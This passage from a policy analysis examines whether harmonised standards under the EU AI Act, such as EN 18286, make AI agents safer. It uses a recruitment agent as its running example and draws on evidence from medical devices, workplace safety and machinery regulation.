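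When discrimination is visible only across hundreds of decisions, it is hard to say when the provider became aware of it. The reporting period might start with a failed weekly test, or only when an investigation confirms the pattern. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 that September. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, it also considers when a system causes an incident indirectly. This matters for recruitment because a recruiter usually approves the agent's rejections, and the provider might otherwise argue that the recruiter alone caused the harm.

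Before informing the authority, the provider must not alter the agent in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes of an incident. An agent with a memory may change every time someone uses it, so the provider should save a snapshot and suspend the agent immediately.

The provider normally reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. If the AI Office supervises the agent, the provider reports to the AI Office instead. The AI Office must then inform the authority in the provider's country, which may not be the country where the rejected applicants live.

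### Standards and release cycles

The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 was released. While JTC 21 was still drafting EN 18286, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025 and replaced it with ChatGPT agent that July. A provider that changed its agent's model every six months would have done so six or seven times in the 41 months between the first request and the citation of EN 18286.

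This mismatch does little harm to a standard on quality management, because a procedure for approving changes can stay the same when the model changes. It is more serious for test methods and lists of attacks. Guidance can follow the technology more closely than standards can. According to Nannini and colleagues, Meta published a rule on 31 October 2025 for limiting the damage from hidden instructions. Spain's data protection authority adopted a version less than four months later. Under the Spanish version, an agent needs human oversight if it combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people. A recruitment agent that reads CVs and can send rejections by itself could easily meet all three conditions.

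But guidance gives no presumption of conformity, while an outdated standard still gives one as long as it is cited, even if attackers have since found a way around its methods.

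## Does the presumption of conformity make products safer

Engineers can learn from a good standard even if it has no legal effect. The presumption of conformity also rewards companies for following the standard, by making their products harder for authorities to challenge. This reward makes products safer only if it leads companies to take useful measures they would otherwise have skipped. The evidence for this is all indirect and comes from medical devices, workplace safety and machinery.

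### How it could help

The company behind the recruitment agent may want to treat older applicants fairly but not know how to test whether the agent does. A standard can prescribe a test, and the presumption gives the company a commercial reason to use it. If unclear duties are the main problem, cited standards should help small and inexperienced providers most, because large ones already employ specialists.

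A company that follows a standard also saves the cost of justifying its own methods from first principles. It could spend the savings on testing or keep them. Lower costs should therefore lead more companies to comply, but will not necessarily make any product safer than the law requires.

If providers use the same test, buyers can compare their products. A bank that sees two agents' error rates for whole vacancies can buy the agent with the lower rate, which gives the other provider a reason to improve. Sales should then move towards safer products, but only where buyers can see the results.

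Enforcement could also become easier. An authority with only a few AI specialists can quickly check whether a provider ran a prescribed test, whereas a dispute over whether a system's accuracy is "appropriate" could last for years. We would therefore expect more checks and faster corrections, especially where the law is vague and the standard is precise.

### How it could fail

With the presumption of conformity, a provider might do only what the standard requires. For example, a safeguard that is not in the standard might remove a fault in the product at a cost of €200,000. Without the presumption, the provider might see a 20% chance that an authority will successfully challenge the product, at a cost of €2 million. The expected loss is €400,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. If the presumption cuts the chance to 5%, the expected loss falls to €100,000, and the provider has no financial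 reason to buy the safeguard.

The figures are invented, but they show why the standard's content matters. If the standard required the safeguard, a provider that left it out would lose the presumption. Products should therefore cluster around the level of safety the standard sets, as the least safe improve and some of the safest get worse. An average accident rate might not show either change.

A provider might also write the required procedures and carry on working as before. Certificates would then become more common without any drop in accidents and errors. If a standard's methods became outdated, its benefit would instead shrink over time, and faults would be concentrated in technology newer than the standard.

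A provider that assesses its own product can misread the standard, or claim to follow it when it does not. The product then has no legal presumption of conformity, but this may go unnoticed. If this is a serious problem, self-assessed products should have more faults than comparable products that an outside body has assessed. The comparison is difficult because the law usually reserves outside assessment for riskier products.

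### Devices approved first in Europe

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) studied 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, using public databases searched up to January 2016. Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had at least one safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the US.

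After adjusting for factors such as device type and company size, Hwang and colleagues estimated that devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

The two groups also contained different kinds of product. The 232 devices include 103 that the US had not approved at all. The adjusted model accounts for these separately, but the simple comparison of 27% with 14% does not.

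Timing could explain part of the difference. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, among devices approved in both places, the median gap between the two approvals was 36.3 months for those that needed a full new US approval and one month for those that took the most common US route. Hwang told TCTMD that the EU did a good job of approving devices quickly, but that the benefits had to be weighed against the risk of letting in dangerous or ineffective devices. Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016) quotes the study's similar conclusion that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to increase the risk of harm.

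Alerts and recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because they depend on who reports problems. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review from 2012, describes a study of British data. Manufacturers issued 62 safety notices in 2006 and 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Manufacturers were probably reporting more, since devices are very unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years.

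Hwang and colleagues still provide good evidence that the EU system of that time let through devices that later had more known problems, but they do not show whether harmonised standards contributed. The EU and US systems also differed in notified bodies, clinical evidence and the timing of approval, and the US regulator also lets manufacturers rely on standards it recognises. The EU has since replaced the law that governed these approvals.

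### Management standards and injuries at work

EN 18286 is a management standard, so studies of other management standards are a closer comparison than the device study, although most of them measure harm to workers rather than customers.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and their injury rates fell slightly. Matching makes the two groups more alike but cannot remove every difference. For example, a company might seek certification because it has just hired an ambitious manager, who would have made the workplace safer anyway.

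ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so a slight improvement is about what one would expect. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was designed to protect workers. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

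The certified workplaces already had fewer injuries than comparable ones before they adopted the standard, so a buyer can treat the certificate as a sign of a safer workplace but not credit the standard with the whole difference. The 20% estimate is meant to exclude this earlier difference. It is the best evidence here that a standard for procedures can change results, if injuries in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the standard.

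Spanish data look much less favourable. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey of 5,147 companies, 1,898 of them certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certified companies did much worse on that measure. Certification was more common in dangerous industries, which probably explains much of the gap. The survey also recorded each company only once, so it cannot show whether accidents fell after certification.

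The American and Spanish results are compatible. A certified construction firm can have more fatal accidents than an uncertified estate agency and still be safer than it would have been without the standard. Comparisons of AI providers will have the same problem, because the companies with the riskiest products have the most reason to adopt EN 18286.

Some companies adopt a standard mainly for appearances. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues review research suggesting that poor performers may seek certificates to deflect scrutiny, and that outside pressure can lead to superficial adoption. Boiral (2007) studied nine organisations certified to ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard, and found a gap between what managers said about the system and what the organisations did. The study shows that a company can pass an audit without fully adopting the practices the certificate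 represents, though nine cases are too few to establish how common this is.

### Official evaluations of machinery law

The European Commission published its *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018) after the directive had applied for more than eight years. The evaluation found the directive on the whole relevant, effective and coherent, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Directive* (2018). But the directive was also meant to let machines move freely between member states, as the Commission's summary page, *Machinery Directive*, explains, so it could have succeeded at opening the market without reducing accidents.

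The evaluation also had no natural comparison group, because the directive applied throughout the EU. Any fall in accidents could have come from better sensors, more automation or a shift of employment out of factories. The first problem the European Commission (2022) listed in its proposal for a new machinery law was that the directive did not sufficiently cover new risks from emerging technologies. This fits the prediction about outdated methods, although the Commission was describing a gap in the law and not just in the standards.

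The UK government reviewed its own machinery regulations, which implemented the same directive. Answers to its questionnaires suggested that the regulations provided a robust framework. But respondents were concerned that people lacked knowledge of the technical requirements, which could let unsafe machines onto the market, and some wanted more enforcement. The review also identified the cost of buying standards as an issue. It relied on a small number of questionnaires, so it is weak evidence about accidents, but it does show a limit to the argument about clear duties, since a standard can't clarify the duties of a manufacturer that hasn't read it.

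### Why none of these studies isolates the presumption

The device study compared two entire regulatory systems. The studies of ISO 9001 and OHSAS 18001 examined voluntary certificates that gave companies no presumption of conformity with EU product law. The machinery evaluations covered the presumption together with the essential requirements, CE marks and the authorities' powers.

To isolate the presumption's effect, researchers would need a case in which a standard's legal effect changed while its content and use stayed the same. Medical devices may offer one, because many manufacturers were already using standards that the Commission cited years later under the 2017 regulation. Researchers could compare incidents before and after citation, with products whose standards were still uncited as a control group. They would have to study standards for particular products, such as hearing aids,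 because almost every manufacturer uses the general standards on quality and risk.

Such a study might find no effect, since notified bodies often accepted the uncited standards anyway. That result would suggest that the standards' safety benefit came from their technical content rather than from the presumption of conformity.

The same study would be harder for AI. Most of the AI standards are new, so providers will start using them at about the same time as the standards gain the presumption. Researchers could learn something from providers that adopt a standard before it is cited, but these providers are likely to be unusually careful.

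### Standards for processes and standards for results

A process standard sets out how a company must work, while a results standard sets out what its product must achieve. For the recruitment agent, a process standard might require the provider to test whether applicants' names affect the ranking, set its own limit and document the outcome. A results standard might specify both the test and the limit, for example that the agent may change its shortlisting decision in no more than ten of 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name.

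Certified management standards are process standards. They specify internal practices but "do not constrain the quality or nature of business outputs", as King and co-authors write in a working paper on why companies adopt them. Machinery standards contain more requirements on results, such as the permitted failure rate of a guillotine's light curtain.

The AI standards are mostly process standards. EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation, and the risk management draft lets the provider decide what risk is acceptable. The logging draft does specify information that the product itself must record, but complete logs don't ensure that the product's decisions are fair.

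The Joint Research Centre said the risk management standard should define both the processes and the outcomes to be achieved, and that applying the oversight standard should lead to verifiable outcomes. It warned that a standard with too many abstract or open requirements would be "highly counterproductive". A provider could spend months documenting how it meets such requirements without learning whether its agent works.

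The OHSAS study is a reason not to dismiss process standards. But a factory can count its injuries to see whether a new procedure has worked, and it is much harder to count unfair rejections by an AI system. The same kind of standard may therefore improve AI less, unless it also requires providers to measure the harm.

### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline for the period before the high-risk requirements apply. It documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. It was still listed as the latest edition on the Index's website in June 2026.

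Compliance documents were much easier to find than test results. Staufer and colleagues found at least one compliance standard documented for 25 of the 30 agents, mostly on matters such as information security. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had safety documentation specific to the agent rather than the underlying model, while nine had reported results on capability benchmarks.

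HubSpot's agents for business customers illustrate the pattern. HubSpot publishes its compliance certifications and reports that an outside company tested its security, but it does not publish the test's methods or results.

Some agents also lacked documented oversight features. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could work autonomously had none. Staufer and colleagues found 21 agents with no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

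Half of the agents referred to a safety framework, such as a developer's policy on dangerous capabilities. Nannini and colleagues give a figure of less than 20% and attribute it to the 2025 index, but that figure probably comes from the 2024 edition. The two editions used different selection criteria, so the increase does not show that developers improved.

The index measures disclosure, not safety. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a developer may run good tests without publishing them. The researchers contacted every company, but only four gave substantive comments. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, such as recruitment.

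A later edition could show whether disclosure improves after December 2027, but it would be a poor test of the presumption of conformity. Many of the 30 agents may never be high-risk under the AI Act. Even the provider of a high-risk agent can comply fully without publishing detailed test results, because it gives its technical documentation to authorities and its accuracy figures to deployers.

### Changing the incentives

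The most direct way to discourage empty paperwork is to put measurable thresholds in the standards. An authority could then repeat the test and compare the result with the threshold, and a provider could not gain the presumption of conformity by choosing an easy target. For medical devices, the BioMed Alliance (2025), which represents medical societies, prefers to have detailed rules in common specifications. It argues that harmonised standards are not an adequate substitute for these from a clinical perspective.

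A single accuracy threshold would suit few AI systems, and providers might tune their products to pass the test. For example, an agent that screens CVs could learn to ignore names and still penalise career breaks. Thresholds make most sense for narrow tests within one use, such as checking whether swapping the names on CVs changes the results, with the provider still responsible for risks the test doesn't cover.

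Outside audits would address the weakness of self-assessment, because an assessor who runs the agent can catch faults that its provider missed or did not want to find. PIP is not the only medical device case that shows the limits of this approach. Many of the devices in the study by Hwang and colleagues needed a notified body's approval in the EU, yet a quarter of those approved first in the EU had an alert or recall. The BioMed Alliance complains that different notified bodies may reach different results on similar devices.

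An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* describes an email in which the sender refused to release clinical data and said the notified body was working on behalf of the manufacturer. An authority could reduce this problem by assigning auditors and setting their fees. For recruitment agents, it could start by having a random sample of products audited, since assessors are scarce and auditing every product would delay the good ones too.

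Publishing test results would cost less than auditing every product and would let more people look for problems. Device companies disclose little when they have a choice. According to the 2012 systematic review, researchers asked the makers of 192 devices under safety alerts for information such as the clinical data behind their approval, and only four supplied it. Hwang and colleagues found published results of the main trials for 37 of 75 major innovations.

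Publication can also change what people buy. Hwang told TCTMD that European sales of devices approved without a clinical trial were poor until trial results appeared. Banks could likewise refuse to buy agents without published error rates. Applicants cannot choose the bank's software, but researchers and equality bodies could use published error rates to decide which products to investigate.

Providers could object that published results reveal trade secrets or help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the details of an unfixed security weakness, but not the rate at which an agent shortlists older applicants. A more serious problem is that providers could choose tests on which their products do well, which would make the figures hard to compare. A standard could supply a common method even if its drafters could not agree on a threshold. Of the five changes, this one probably offers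 the most benefit for the least effort, because it would let buyers compare products and give authorities evidence for setting thresholds later.

Fixed review dates would address standards whose methods have become outdated. The Commission could, for example, cite a standard for three years and renew the citation only after checking the standard against recent incidents and attacks. Without a deadline, officials and standards bodies can keep postponing the review. But EN 18286 took 41 months to produce, so a revision could be late. Careful providers would then lose the presumption through no fault of their own, and the Commission would be under pressure to renew the old text without reviewing it. It would be safer to put fast-changing material, such as lists of attacks, in a separate part with its own expiry date.

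The early review should be automatic. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues, 2025) found that notified bodies rarely attach conditions to certificates for high-risk medical devices. If they seldom use an optional power over a single product, the Commission may be just as reluctant to impose an early review on a whole industry.

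Liability can encourage safety without anyone having to predict the fault. A provider that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to buy the €200,000 safeguard even if no standard requires it. This incentive is strongest if following the standard does not excuse the provider. But a provider that must pay either way may see less reason to follow the standard. Uncertain claims can also make insurance expensive for small firms.

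Even if legislators extended product liability to discriminatory rejections, most victims would never know they had a claim. Published shortlisting rates would give them a starting point for finding out.
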